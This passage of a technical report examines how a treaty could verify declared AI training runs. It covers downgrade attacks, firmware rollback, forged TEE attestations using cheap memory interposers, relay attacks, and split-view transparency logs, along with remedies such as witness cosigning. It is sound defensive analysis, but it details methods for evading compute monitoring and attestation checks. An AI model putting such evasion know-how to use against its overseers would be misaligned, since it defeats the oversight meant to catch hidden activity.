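4. After about 40,000 SSLv2 connections and $2^{50}$ steps of computation, it recovers the secret of one recorded connection.

The DROWN attack, published by Aviram and colleagues in 2016, can decrypt a recorded TLS connection by sending queries to any server that accepts the older protocol SSLv2 and uses the same RSA key. Neither the browser nor the server it contacted has to support SSLv2. The attack took less than eight hours and \$440 of rented computing. Aviram and colleagues found that 33% of all HTTPS servers were vulnerable, although only about 17% accepted SSLv2. The rest shared a key with another server that did,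 such as the same company's mail server. The internet's standards body had prohibited SSLv2 in 2011.

State B could face a similar problem with a data centre that had upgraded every chip. If a test laboratory elsewhere in State A still ran the old software with the same keys, State A might be able to use the laboratory's machines to forge evidence about the data centre.

### Detecting a downgrade

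Later versions of SSL added a check on all previous messages so that the two sides would notice if someone had changed them. Canetti and colleagues warned in 2002 that such a check fails if it relies on the session key, because an attacker who can break a weak session key can also forge the check.

TLS still had this weakness in 2015, when Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues described Logjam. An attacker between the browser and the server replaces the encryption options in the browser's first message with export-grade ones. The server replies with a 512-bit prime for the key exchange and signs it, but the signature doesn't cover the choice of encryption. The attacker edits the reply to show normal encryption, and the browser accepts the short prime. The final check on the messages uses the session key, so the attacker has to calculate that key in time to forge the check. Adrian and colleagues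 spent a week preparing for one particular prime and could then break a connection in about a minute. Because 82% of the vulnerable servers used the same prime, this preparation was enough to attack connections to 7% of the million most popular websites.

In TLS 1.3, the server signs the whole conversation so far with its long-term key, which an attacker can't get by breaking a weak session key. Servers still have to support browsers that support only TLS 1.2, so TLS 1.3 also includes a warning. When a server that supports 1.3 agrees to use 1.2, it ends the random number it sends with bytes that spell "DOWNGRD", followed by a version code. A browser that supports 1.3 closes the connection if it receives these bytes, because they show that someone has interfered. The attacker can't remove the warning if the server signs the number, as it does in most TLS 1.2 connections. Under the older RSA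 method that DROWN exploits, the server doesn't sign the number, so the warning gives no protection.

Servers often use the same certificate for TLS 1.2 and TLS 1.3, so TLS 1.3 also needs domain separation. A TLS 1.2 signature covers data that begin with 32 bytes from the browser and 32 from the server. An attacker posing as a browser could choose its 32 bytes to try to make the signed data look like a TLS 1.3 message. TLS 1.3 therefore puts 64 spaces and a label in front of everything it signs. A TLS 1.2 signature would fit this format only if the server's 32 bytes were almost all spaces, which practically never happens.

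Bhargavan, Brzuska and colleagues gave a general definition in *Downgrade Resilience in Key-Exchange Protocols* (2016). Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the lists of versions and settings that two parties support, and let $\text{Nego}(c_1, c_2)$ be what they would choose if nobody interfered. A protocol is downgrade-resilient if, whenever a party completes a session, the version and settings $m$ that it uses satisfy

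$$m = \text{Nego}(c_1, c_2)$$

except with negligible probability. For example, if the chip supports versions 1 to 3 and the inspection computer supports versions 2 to 4, they must end up with version 3. An attacker may still be able to block the session, but can't push it down to version 2.

This definition protects two honest parties from an outsider. In a treaty, the party that wants the weaker version may be State A itself, which can say that its chips don't support anything newer. The protocol would then correctly choose the old version. State B therefore has to refuse any version below a set minimum. It could also adapt the TLS warning by requiring every chip that supports version 3 to include that fact in the signed part of its version 2 statements. State A could then claim that a chip was too old to upgrade only if that were true.

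### Reinstalling old firmware

A minimum version requirement is useless if State A can extract a chip's key through an old version and use it to sign statements that appear to come from the new one. Buhren, Werling and Seifert demonstrated this danger in *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, a 2019 study of AMD server processors. The processors encrypt the memory of a cloud customer's virtual machine and attest that they have done so, so the customer doesn't have to trust the cloud provider.

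Buhren and colleagues used flaws in the firmware to extract the processor's attestation keys. AMD had already fixed the flaws, but first-generation Epyc processors would still install the older firmware, which carried a valid AMD signature. A dishonest provider could reinstall it, extract the keys, and sign false attestations. The researchers concluded that no software update could prevent this on those processors.

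The same distinction between genuine and current firmware matters for accelerators. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that each GPU has a key fused into it and runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. Because NVIDIA has also signed every earlier release, a signature shows where the firmware came from but not whether it is current, so a chip needs a separate defence against rollback.

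One such defence is a row of fuses that the chip can blow but never restore. Each blown fuse raises the lowest firmware version the chip will load. The number of fuses limits how many times the manufacturer can raise this minimum, and an update that raises it too early can leave a chip with no working firmware.

Another defence gives every version its own attestation key. The boot code passes version $v$ of the firmware a key $k_v$, where the keys form a chain:

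$$k_{v-1} = H(k_v).$$

Version 7 can calculate version 6's key by hashing its own, but version 6 can't reverse the hash to find version 7's key. If State A reinstalls version 6 and extracts its key, it can forge statements from version 6 and earlier, but State B already refuses those statements. AMD's later server processors also tie the attestation key to the firmware version. DICE has a similar effect, because the device mixes a hash of its firmware into the secret it derives its keys from. All of these schemes depend on the boot code, so an attacker who breaks it can get the keys for every version.

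### Who may retire a version

Each of these defences requires somebody to decide that a version is no longer acceptable. On the web, a few browser makers can do this. After Logjam, they began to reject short primes, and websites had to adapt. A treaty between two states has no comparable party that can make this decision for both of them.

If State B alone can retire a version, it can disqualify State A's chips whenever it wants to cause trouble. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 declared chips can't upgrade. Over 60 days they provide 288,000 chip-hours, all of which State B would have to treat as unexplained. If both states have to agree, State A can keep a flawed version in use by refusing. And a 60-day transition period would give State A enough time to falsify the entire declared run.

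If State B finds a flaw in a version and asks to retire it, State A learns that there is a flaw to look for. The states could avoid this by setting an expiry date for each version in advance, perhaps three years after its release, so that neither has to explain why it is ending. They would also need a plan in case the replacement isn't ready, such as re-running more segments until it is.

Chips of this kind run only firmware that the manufacturer signs, so the manufacturer also has power. If NVIDIA made the chips, an American company would decide which firmware versions could run in a Chinese data centre. China might reasonably ask for a second signature from an organisation it trusts, but either signatory could then block an urgent firmware fix.

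Some proposed designs would make retirement even harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes 10,000 small security blocks spread across a chip, each of which checks a licence before it lets the surrounding circuits work. The blocks hold the public keys for these checks in MaskROM, memory whose contents the factory fixes permanently. State A would find it difficult to disable so many blocks, but nobody could change their keys. If someone stole the matching private key, or a quantum computer broke the signature scheme, the states would have to replace the chips. The paper cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip mechanisms, and another four years to deploy them widely enough.

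### What happens to old evidence

The two states would also need rules for evidence that State B accepted under a version it has since retired. How much of it remains useful depends on what went wrong:

| Problem | Evidence that State B can still use |
|---|---|
| Someone extracts a chip's key | Statements that reached the log before the theft |
| The version was flawed from the start | Only evidence that doesn't rely on the flawed check |
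| The hash function weakens | Commitments that State A renewed beforehand |

A signature doesn't prove when the chip made it, so a thief can use a stolen key to sign statements with last year's date. The log lets State B detect this, because a backdated statement would be missing from the old roots that State B has kept. However, State B usually won't know the date of the theft. If researchers show in 2035 that a chip's key was extractable, State A might have extracted it in 2030, and State B would have to decide how far back to distrust the chip's statements.

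If a version had a flaw from the start, the log does not help, because false statements would have entered it on time and with valid signatures. State B might still be able to re-run some segments if State A has the checkpoints and the data, and someone still has chips that can reproduce the calculation.

If a hash function is weakening, State A would have to commit to each checkpoint again with a stronger function while the old one is still secure, and show that both commitments contain the same data. Signing the log's latest root with the new function isn't enough, because that root still depends on the old hashes beneath it. Once someone can find different data with the same hash under the old function, they can substitute a different checkpoint without changing the root.

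This means keeping the checkpoints for as long as the evidence matters. For a model with a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each, the 1,000 checkpoints in the training example take up 2,000 terabytes, not counting the optimiser's data. A state could easily afford the storage, but it would have to protect the files for decades, because anyone who copied them would have the model at every stage of its training.

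## Laboratory attacks on hardware attestation and how to tie it to a claim

Separate keys and minimum versions help State B confirm that a statement is an attestation and that current firmware produced it. State B also needs to know which computation the attestation concerns and which machine it came from.

### What a report contains

Most processors that can attest do so for a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), which runs a program out of reach of the other software on the machine, including the operating system. Intel offers SGX, which protects part of an application, and TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine. AMD's SEV-SNP also protects a virtual machine. Four parts of an attestation report matter here:

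- The *measurement* is a hash of the code and configuration that the TEE started with.
- The *version* identifies the processor's firmware.
- The *chip identity* is a number unique to one processor. AMD puts it in the report, and Intel puts it in the certificate that comes with the report.
- The *report data* is a short field that the software inside the TEE can fill with any value.

Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* points out that an attestation report gives no evidence of the processor's location. Someone with custody of a server can run it in a basement and still produce a valid report.

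The measurement covers only what was present at launch, so it stays the same if the program later loads different weights. The report data therefore has to tie the report to a particular claim. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a similar link for grant applications that a language model scores. A signed record links the application's hash, the measurement of the model and scoring rules, and the output. An auditor could then check that the agency used the declared model on the original application, but not that the score was fair.

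### What State B needs in the field

For segment $i$ of the training run, the software could compute

$$d = H(\text{tag},\, n,\, \text{sid},\, h,\, c_i,\, i,\, \ell)$$

and put $d$ in the field. The tag marks the purpose, as in the previous section. The other values are State B's fresh challenge $n$, the session identifier, the hash $h$ of the proof's full statement, the commitment $c_i$ to the model at the end of the segment, the segment number, and the log position $\ell$, which consists of the log's current size and root. State A sends these values with the report, and State B recomputes $d$. Leaving one out would give State A an opening:

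| Missing value | What State A could do |
|---|---|
| Fresh challenge | Present reports that it collected in advance |
| Session identifier | Count one report in two runs, if State B uses the same daily challenge for both |
| Hash of the full statement | Pair the report with a proof that names a different program or dataset |
| Model commitment | Get a report for a model that the machine never loaded |
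| Segment number | Count one report for two segments with identical statements, such as segments that leave the weights unchanged |
| Log position | Attach the report to a different version of the log |

The model commitment is needed even though the proof's statement already contains it, because the statement comes from State A's ordinary computer. The software in the TEE has to calculate $c_i$ from the weights in its own memory and check that the statement contains the same value. A large model is spread over many machines, so each machine can only do this for its own share of the weights. If $c_i$ is the root of a Merkle tree, each machine can report its branch, and State B can check that the branches combine to give $c_i$.

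Even a complete field would not expose last year's run if the software only had to load a checkpoint. With 1,000 segments in 60 days, each segment takes about 86 minutes, so State A could load an old checkpoint, get its report within a few minutes, and spend the rest of the time on the forbidden model. The software therefore has to carry out the 1,000 training steps itself and fill in the field only at the end. State B would have to study the code to confirm that it does.

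The program in the TEE also depends on the ordinary software that calls it. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) notes that with TEEs such as SGX, an attacker can call a genuine protected program from a tampered application. The attacker can then change the inputs and results or call functions in the wrong order, and the attestation may still pass. The training program should therefore check its starting weights and data against the statement before it begins, and refuse to start a segment out of order.

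### Genuine evidence from the wrong machine

State A can also forward State B's challenge to a different machine, as the chess novice forwarded moves. Bryan Parno called this the *cuckoo attack* in 2008. A user wants to know whether their computer is infected, so they ask its security chip for an attestation. Malware on the computer forwards the request to a clean machine that the attacker owns and passes back the answer. The attestation is genuine, but the user wrongly concludes that their own computer is clean.

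In the training example, State A could do the declared run on undeclared machines and forward State B's challenges to them, leaving the declared chips free for other work. State B can prevent this by keeping a register of chip identities and rejecting reports from any other chip. As long as the keys are safe, State B's compute accounting doesn't depend on where the chips are, because a registered chip that was training the declared model couldn't have trained another model at the same time. But the register must list the same chips that inspectors counted. If they counted 10,000 chips in a hall without checking their identities, State A could have registered 10,000 others.

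Location matters more when State B has secrets to protect. Before State B sends secret test questions to a model in State A's data centre, for example, it needs to know that its encrypted connection ends inside the TEE and not at a computer that State A can read. *Attested TLS* protocols tie an attestation to a TLS connection, often by putting information about the server's certificate in the report data.

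*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes two attacks on such protocols. The first is a *diversion attack*, which Sakurai credits to a formal analysis by Muhammad Usama Sardar, Mariam Moustafa and Tuomas Aura. If two machines run identical software, their measurements match, so an attacker can steer a client to the wrong one without the client noticing. In the second, a *relay attack*, the attacker opens a session with the genuine TEE, reuses its attestation in a separate session with the client, and can then read both sides of the conversation. The relay attack works against protocols that put only a challenge in the report data. If the report data also covers the server's certificate, the attacker needs a private key that should never leave the TEE.

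Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, give a common account of these failures, which they call *endpoint-substitution relays*. The client accepts an endpoint where the attacker can read its request, and the attacker forwards the request to the genuine service so that the answer looks right. The attacker first needs whatever credentials identify the service, which State A would normally have because it runs the service. There are then two ways to satisfy the attestation check:

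- The attacker uses a live TEE that the client's rules accept, perhaps with an ordinary computer in front of it.
- The attacker copies the secret key that the attestation covers, and uses it on an ordinary computer.

In several existing designs, one long-lived key both identifies the service and appears in the attestation, so an attacker who steals that key once can use the second method. Gu and colleagues propose attesting the temporary key that the server makes for each connection, so that a key copied from an earlier connection would be useless. Their system, TLSLatch, holds back the client's data until the attestation check succeeds, and needs no changes to the application. It completed small requests 57 to 66% faster than a design that wraps the connection in a second encrypted tunnel. However, their analysis assumes that nobody can forge the attestation.

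### Forging reports with cheap equipment

Three groups of attacks in 2025 showed that this assumption fails if the attacker can open the server. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted a key that Intel uses to certify attestation keys from a machine that Intel's system rated fully up to date. With it they could sign any SGX or TDX report they liked. The attacker must control the operating system and insert a device between a memory module and its slot. The equipment cost less than \$1,000, while earlier work had estimated about \$170,000 for such a setup.

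Accounts differ on how long an attack takes. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes a press report of a three-minute attack. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of Ritual, which uses TEEs, gives about 15 minutes. Neither figure includes the time needed to develop the attack.

Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine on recent AMD processors. AMD had added a feature to these processors to prevent earlier attacks of this kind, but the feature doesn't stop someone with access to the memory wiring.

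The second attack, Battering RAM, used a device that cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, where some of the researchers work. Intel acknowledges that the attack gives the attacker arbitrary access to SGX-protected memory and can reach SGX attestation keys. WireTap, a predecessor of TEE.fail that works on servers with older memory, can also reach these keys.

The manufacturers do not regard these attacks as failures of their products. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for a fix, because SEV-SNP was never meant to withstand physical attacks. Intel (2025) takes the same position on TEE.fail. An optional integrity mode on Intel's newer processors gives some protection against Battering RAM, but Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't fix the underlying weakness with a firmware update. The weakness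 is that the processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext.

To physically attack the servers that an ordinary cloud customer uses, an attacker would have to break into a data centre. In the treaty, State A owns the servers and employs the technicians. It also controls the operating systems, but TEEs are designed to protect against that. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Goodin, 2025) notes that manufacturers promise protection even when an attacker has completely compromised the server's operating system. They exclude physical attacks, which are the kind State A is best placed to carry out.

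Once State A has a machine's key, the design of the report data gives State B no assurance. State A can calculate $d$ correctly for any claim, add the measurement of the approved software, and sign the result on an ordinary computer.

State B's register of chip identities still has some value. The manufacturer's certificate ties each key to one chip, so State A has to attack every registered machine and can't forge reports for the whole data centre with a key from a second-hand server. If every server holds eight accelerators, 10,000 accelerators need 1,250 servers. At 15 minutes per server, attacking them all would take about 310 hours, or four working days for ten technicians, which might deter an individual attacker but would not deter a state.

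### The effect on accelerators

Most of the computation in the training example happens on accelerators. Chuang and colleagues did not report extracting a key from one, but they didn't need to, because NVIDIA's Confidential Computing mode pairs an accelerator with a protected virtual machine on the server's main processor. The accelerator signs a report on its own identity and firmware, while the processor's report covers the software that tells the accelerator what to compute.

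Chuang and colleagues used forged processor reports to present an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. They passed the NVIDIA check while running their workload without TEE protection. If State B registered the accelerators too, State A would have to use reports from the declared ones, which would be easy. A declared accelerator could produce a genuine report about its firmware while training the forbidden model, and State A could forge a processor report to make it appear that the approved software was in control.

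### Remedies and their new trust assumptions

Several proposals give the verifier more evidence about the machine behind a report, but each also requires the verifier to trust somebody or something new.

| Remedy | What it adds | What State B newly trusts |
|---|---|---|
| TEE Anchor | The owner signs a certificate for each chip identity | The owner's guards, suppliers and signing key |
| TPM binding | The report is tied to a security chip that the data centre's operator has certified | The operator and the security chip |
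| PRA-TLS | Two protected programs check that they share a machine | The security chip, firmware, operating system and a monitoring program |
| Proof of Cloud | Witnesses record which chips are in which place | The witnesses and the organisations that run the register |
| Physical guarding | Guards, seals and cameras keep attackers away from the machines | The guards and their equipment |

Sakurai found that TEE Anchor added about 5.2 milliseconds (36%) to the verification of a TDX report and about 5.5 milliseconds to that of an SGX report. Every operation took less than 10 milliseconds, though the figures for Arm's design come from an emulator because no hardware was available. TPM binding takes longer, at 300 to 550 milliseconds for each statement the TPM signs. Neither delay would matter to State B, since each machine needs only one report every 86 minutes.

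The more important difference is who makes the endorsement. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the owner's machines. In the treaty, State A is both the owner and the suspected attacker, so its certificate would show only that State A claims to own the machines. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements have the same limitation and work only with Intel's processors. But TEE Anchor lets any organisation issue certificates, so State B's inspectors or a joint body could issue them instead, after reading each chip's identity in a hall that State A can't enter alone. The certificates would record the result of this physical inspection, which would still be needed.

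PRA-TLS detects relays by using a key that protected programs can derive only if they run on the same machine and come from the same signer. This would stop State A from forwarding a challenge to another machine. But Sasaki and colleagues assume that an attacker can't modify the Linux kernel after the machine starts, and State A administers that kernel. TPM binding has a similar problem, because State A also has custody of the TPM. Sakurai adds that researchers have attacked some TPMs without physical access.

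Proof of Cloud is the closest match to a treaty's situation, since it is meant for organisations that don't trust one another. Its members would keep a signed register of chips and their locations, and add machines by majority vote. According to the Ritual employee's post, only the first stage was operating, and it doesn't scale well because human witnesses check each processor. Two rival states would also have to replace the majority vote, because neither could outvote the other.

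### How far the results apply to guarded data centres

The laboratory attacks don't show that an outsider could defeat a large cloud provider. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control. An intruder would have to get equipment past these, fit it to a live system and retrieve the data, probably with help from several people who might talk. The post argues this is reasonable protection in most cases.

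The same guards would not stop State A, because they answer to its government or to a company that must obey it. A government may not even need the equipment. The post notes that in 2023 the United States issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which demand records and forbid the recipient to mention the demand. It speculates that a government could also compel a processor manufacturer to hand over keys for individual chips. Only a state with such a manufacturer under its jurisdiction could do this, so in a treaty between the United States and China the risk would fall mainly on China.

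State B would therefore need to guard the servers in ways that don't depend on State A, such as using its own seals and cameras and a rule that neither state's technicians open a server alone. The laboratory attacks require someone to open the server and normally switch it off to fit the device, so State B could treat an unexplained restart as a possible attack. With 1,250 servers running for 60 days, many restarts would have innocent causes, and inspectors would need a way to examine the memory slots without learning State A's secrets.

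It also matters when the guarding starts, because State A could extract the keys before the inspectors arrive. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements offer a partial solution, since resetting a processor gives it a new identifier and makes old endorsements invalid. Sakurai lists resettable identifiers as future work for TEE Anchor. The states would have to secure the hall first, then inspect and reset the machines, and only then register them. Otherwise, State A could keep using the keys it had already taken to forge reports from outside the hall.

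## What monitoring of public logs shows about split views

An attestation that includes the log's size and root is tied to one version of the log, but State B can't tell from it whether other readers have the same version. Web browsers have the same problem with the public logs of website certificates, and the history of those logs shows how often conflicting versions have been discovered.

### A log with eight entries

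Suppose State A's log holds eight commitments, $d_0$ to $d_7$. In the design that Laurie, Messeri and Stradling set out in *RFC 9162*, the operator first hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until one value is left:

$$h_i = H(0, d_i), \qquad h_{01} = H(1, h_0, h_1), \qquad h_{0123} = H(1, h_{01}, h_{23}), \qquad R_8 = H(1, h_{0123}, h_{4567}).$$

The leading 0 or 1 is a form of domain separation, which stops anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry. State A then signs a *tree head*, which contains the size of the log (8), the root $R_8$ and the time.

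An *inclusion proof* shows that an entry is in the tree. For $d_3$, State A sends $h_2$, $h_{01}$ and $h_{4567}$. State B hashes $d_3$ to get $h_3$, combines it with $h_2$ to get $h_{23}$, and continues up the tree. If the result equals $R_8$, $d_3$ is in the log.

A *consistency proof* shows that a newer tree extends an older one. Suppose State B kept the tree head from when the log had six entries and the root was $R_6 = H(1, h_{0123}, h_{45})$. State A sends $h_{0123}$, $h_{45}$ and $h_{67}$. State B checks that the first two hashes give $R_6$ and that all three give $R_8$. If both checks pass, the first six entries haven't changed.

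### Two histories with valid proofs

Suppose the treaty also has an inspectorate that works inside the data centre and compares hashes of the weights in the chips' memory with the log. State B can't enter, so it compares the log with State A's proofs. State A is training a forbidden model and keeps two versions of the log. It shows State B the commitments from last year's run, which match the proofs from that run, and shows the inspectorate the commitments to the forbidden model, which match the memory.

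Each reader can detect some kinds of cheating alone. If State A removes or changes an entry that State B has already seen, it can't produce a valid consistency proof, and if it leaves out an entry, it can't prove that entry's inclusion. But neither reader can detect the other's tree, because every proof it receives is correct for its own tree. Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues (2020) point out in *Think Global, Act Local* that an operator can always show different logs to readers who communicate only with the operator, by keeping a separate log for each reader and running every operation on each log honestly.

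The two readers can discover the split by comparing tree heads. If both heads are for eight entries and the roots differ, anyone with State A's public key can confirm that the same key signed both. If State B's head is for six entries and the inspectorate's is for eight, they have to ask State A for a consistency proof, and State A may claim that its server is down. *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (2015) notes that a wrong proof or no answer is not tangible evidence against the log.

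A training log is small enough to avoid this difficulty. A thousand 32-byte commitments take up 32 kilobytes, so the inspectorate can keep every entry. It can then calculate the root of its first six entries and compare it with State B's signed head. If they differ, the entries and the two heads together are evidence that any third state can check.

State A also can't merge the two trees later, because any new head that extends one conflicts with the other. It has to maintain both, and if readers have kept their tree heads, comparing them months later would still expose the split.

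This evidence shows that State A's key signed two histories, but not which of them is true. State A could also claim that its key was stolen. The CoSi paper, *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015), points out that someone who steals a log's key can show false versions of the log to chosen readers without the operator's knowledge. The treaty would therefore have to make each state responsible for its own log key, whoever used it.

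### The record of Certificate Transparency

Certificate Transparency is the largest deployment of such logs. When a browser connects to a bank, it relies on a certificate in which a certificate authority vouches for the bank's public key. Any of the hundreds of authorities could issue a false certificate for the bank, so browsers require each certificate to come with receipts from at least two logs. A receipt is a log's signed promise to add the certificate, usually within 24 hours. Monitors download all the entries, and the bank can look for certificates it never ordered. Treitz and Künnemann (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, give the example of Symantec, an authority whose rogue certificates turned up in the logs.

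The system gives less protection against a dishonest log. Because split views are possible, Laurie and colleagues warn that readers have to treat each log as a trusted third party. Treitz and Künnemann found that none of the browsers they examined checks that a certificate is in the log, partly because asking the log would reveal which websites the user visits. Chrome instead lets users volunteer to send a random sample of certificates to a monitor that Google runs. If that monitor checks each certificate with probability $p$, an attacker who uses $n$ false certificates on these volunteers is caught with probability $1 - (1-p)^n$. If $p$ is 1%, an attacker who uses 300 false certificates has a 95% chance of being caught, but an attack on one person would probably succeed.

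Andrew Ayer, who runs a monitor called Cert Spotter, has counted the failures of these logs. *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* lists 23 between 2016 and 2025, and he classes 16 of them as fatal to the log. In a treaty, the same faults could easily look like cheating:

| Failure | Cases | What State B might suspect |
|---|---|---|
| The operator never added an entry it had promised | 6 | State A is hiding a checkpoint |
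| The operator added entries late | 5 | State A is still deciding which history to record |
| The log was offline for days | 5 | State A is avoiding a consistency check |
| The operator signed conflicting tree heads | 4 | State A is keeping two histories |
| Data loss, an inconsistent entry or a compromised key | 1 each | State A is destroying or forging records |

Ayer counts four proven cases of conflicting heads in about ten years and attributes all of them to mistakes. In 2016, an operator reused a real log's key for a test log. In 2017, another made an error while recovering a database. In 2020, an operator connected a test log to a production data store, which affected two logs. On this count, there is no proven case of a deliberate split view.

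That is only weak evidence that operators have been honest. Monitors could catch these mistakes because the conflicting tree heads were visible to any of them. A deliberate attacker would show the second version only to the victim, whose browser would not compare tree heads with anyone. According to Meiklejohn and colleagues, hardly anybody had deployed a system for doing so by 2020. An operator caught presenting two histories could also claim to have misconfigured a test server, and nobody could tell from the signatures alone whether this was true.

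### One flipped bit

A log can fail through no fault of its operator. On 30 June 2021, Cert Spotter downloaded the first 65,569,149 entries of Yeti 2022, a log run by the company DigiCert, and calculated a root that did not match the signed tree head. Ayer explains in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021) that one bit of the hash of entry 65,562,066 had changed before DigiCert signed the head, probably because of a hardware error or a cosmic ray.

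DigiCert could not repair the log. To match the signed root, it would have had to find an entry that produced the damaged hash, which is computationally infeasible. It also couldn't sign a corrected root for the same tree size, because the log would then have two conflicting heads. In *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, O'Brien (2021) announced that Chrome would retire the log on 21 July and stressed that there was no evidence DigiCert was at fault.

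Ayer confirmed the diagnosis by flipping each bit of the correct hash until he found the damaged version in the tree. State B could use the same test to tell a damaged hash from a substituted entry, because the hash of a different entry would differ in about half of its 256 bits. The test would not show whether the damage was accidental, because State A could flip a bit itself if it wanted an excuse to abandon a log.

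Websites were unaffected because each certificate has receipts from several logs, and browsers need only one of those logs to still be in good standing. State A could likewise enter each commitment in logs run by different organisations. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) points out that using two logs does little against a split view if the same group operates both.

Some of the other failures would matter less in a treaty. *DigiCert working to address log issues* (2025) reports that a DigiCert log had 1.25 billion entries but ran on software that DigiCert had tested only up to a billion. A training log would never get near that size. Ayer also recommends that operators issue a receipt only after they have signed and stored a tree head that includes the entry. State A could easily do this because each segment takes about 86 minutes, and State B could then insist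 on an inclusion proof instead of a promise to include the entry.

### Remedies and who must be honest

The simplest remedy is *gossip*, in which readers send each other the tree heads they have received. State B and the inspectorate could do this every day, as long as they have a connection that State A can't block or alter. Gossip lets readers detect a split view afterwards, but does not prevent one.

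Treitz and Künnemann used automated proof software to study gossip and found that a monitor that receives tree heads from readers can identify a log that shows two histories. However, it can't tell whether the hidden certificate was false, because it has only the heads. Chrome's volunteers send the actual certificates, so Google's monitor can also determine whether a hidden certificate was false. State B and the inspectorate should therefore exchange log entries as well as tree heads.

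*Aggregation-Based Certificate Transparency Gossip* (2018) proposes that routers collect tree heads as they pass through the network, so readers don't have to do anything. This wouldn't suit the treaty well, because State A controls the networks on its own territory.

Witnesses can stop a split view before anyone accepts it. A witness keeps the last tree head it signed and cosigns a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. Readers reject any head that doesn't have enough cosignatures. Let $N$ be the number of witnesses, $F$ the largest number that might be dishonest, and $Q$ the number of cosignatures a reader requires. Two conflicting heads need $2Q$ cosignatures between them, and there are only $N$ witnesses, so at least $2Q - N$ of them must have signed both. An honest witness never does this. State A therefore can't get two conflicting heads accepted if

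$$2Q - N > F, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad Q > \frac{N+F}{2}.$$

If two of seven witnesses might be dishonest, readers need five cosignatures to rule out a split view. Meiklejohn and colleagues prove a version of this condition and note that one honest witness is enough if readers require every witness to sign.

A high threshold also makes the log easier to block. If dishonest witnesses refuse to sign, the log can grow only while at least $Q$ honest ones are online. With seven witnesses, two of them dishonest, and a threshold of five, all five honest witnesses would have to stay online. With eleven witnesses, two of them still dishonest, a threshold of seven is safe and allows two honest witnesses to be offline.

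The condition applies only if all readers rely on the same set of witnesses. If State B accepts one group of seven and the inspectorate accepts another, State A can show each group a different tree, and every witness can honestly sign what it sees. Meiklejohn and colleagues leave changes to the set of witnesses for future work. A new witness has no earlier tree head to compare with the current one, so its first cosignature is weak evidence.

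Readers may also insist on particular witnesses. If the inspectorate accepts only heads that State B has cosigned, State A can't give it a history that conflicts with State B's, and State B doesn't have to trust any neutral organisation to prevent this. But State B could then stop the log by refusing to sign. The treaty could require a witness to publish its evidence whenever it refuses.

In the scheme that Meiklejohn and colleagues tested, each witness signs separately, which avoids the interactive signing that made CoSi forgeable. A tree head is 112 bytes, and each cosignature adds 64 bytes. In their simulations with a 100-millisecond network delay, readers collected the signatures in about 0.2 seconds. Public witness services are still at an early stage. Both transparency.dev and IPng's *Certificate Transparency* list staging witnesses, but their production witnesses are still in preparation.

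*Anchoring* means publishing each tree head in several places that the operator doesn't control, such as other organisations' logs. *CLL* (2026), a draft submitted to the internet's standards body, describes a similar arrangement for a party that keeps its own log, as State A does. The party signs the state of its log and sends it to outside witnesses, which check it against what they received before. If State B and the inspectorate both check every place for conflicting heads, one honestly run place is enough to expose a split.

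| Remedy | Who must be honest | How State A could still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Gossip | The readers who compare heads | Cut the connection between them |
| Collection by routers | The network operators | Control the network that a reader uses |
| Cosigning | All but $F$ of the witnesses | Get readers to accept separate groups of witnesses |
| Anchoring | At least one place that both readers check | Get readers to check different places |

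### Records of AI models and training

AI developers can already use public logs for finished models. Sigstore, a project for signing software, runs a log called Rekor. It announced the general release of a new version in *Rekor v2 GA*, and that version's log opened in October 2025. A model is a set of files, so a developer can sign it and log the signature as with other software. A user can then check that they have the files the developer signed, and the developer can watch for signatures in its name that it didn't make. The signature doesn't show how the developer trained the model.

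Some research systems record the training too. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform that runs training jobs and signs a record of each one, including hashes of the datasets, the starting model, the settings and the result. It is a proof of concept and supports only simple kinds of model. Users can't run their own code on it, since they could then falsify the record. The signature is only as trustworthy as the platform's operator, so State B would not accept one from a platform that State A ran alone.

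Vandendriessche and colleagues also describe Atlas, which avoids relying on the operator by running in Intel's TDX environment and writing each training step to a transparency ledger. But if State A used a stolen key to forge TDX attestations, the ledger would preserve the false entries just as it does true ones.

A log proves only that someone made an entry, so others still have to check whether the entry is true. Filippo Valsorda describes a log as a way for the operator to stake its reputation while others check. In Certificate Transparency, a bank can check entries against the certificates it knows it ordered. State B has no such knowledge of State A's checkpoints, so it needs proofs, re-runs or inspections to find out whether a commitment is accurate.

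The log may also be incomplete. Akgül and colleagues list partial logging and cherry-picked checkpoints among the ways to cheat on a proof of training. For example, State A could train several models and log only the one that complies with the treaty. A deadline for each entry would stop State A from waiting until the runs had finished to choose which one to log, but it could still train the others in parallel without logging them.

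Under Certificate Transparency, browsers reject unlogged certificates, so a certificate missing from the log is useless. But a model that State A trains in secret works just as well as one it logs. State B therefore has to look for unlogged training by accounting for chip-hours, which covers only the chips it knows about.

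## What machine-checked analysis finds and what it leaves out

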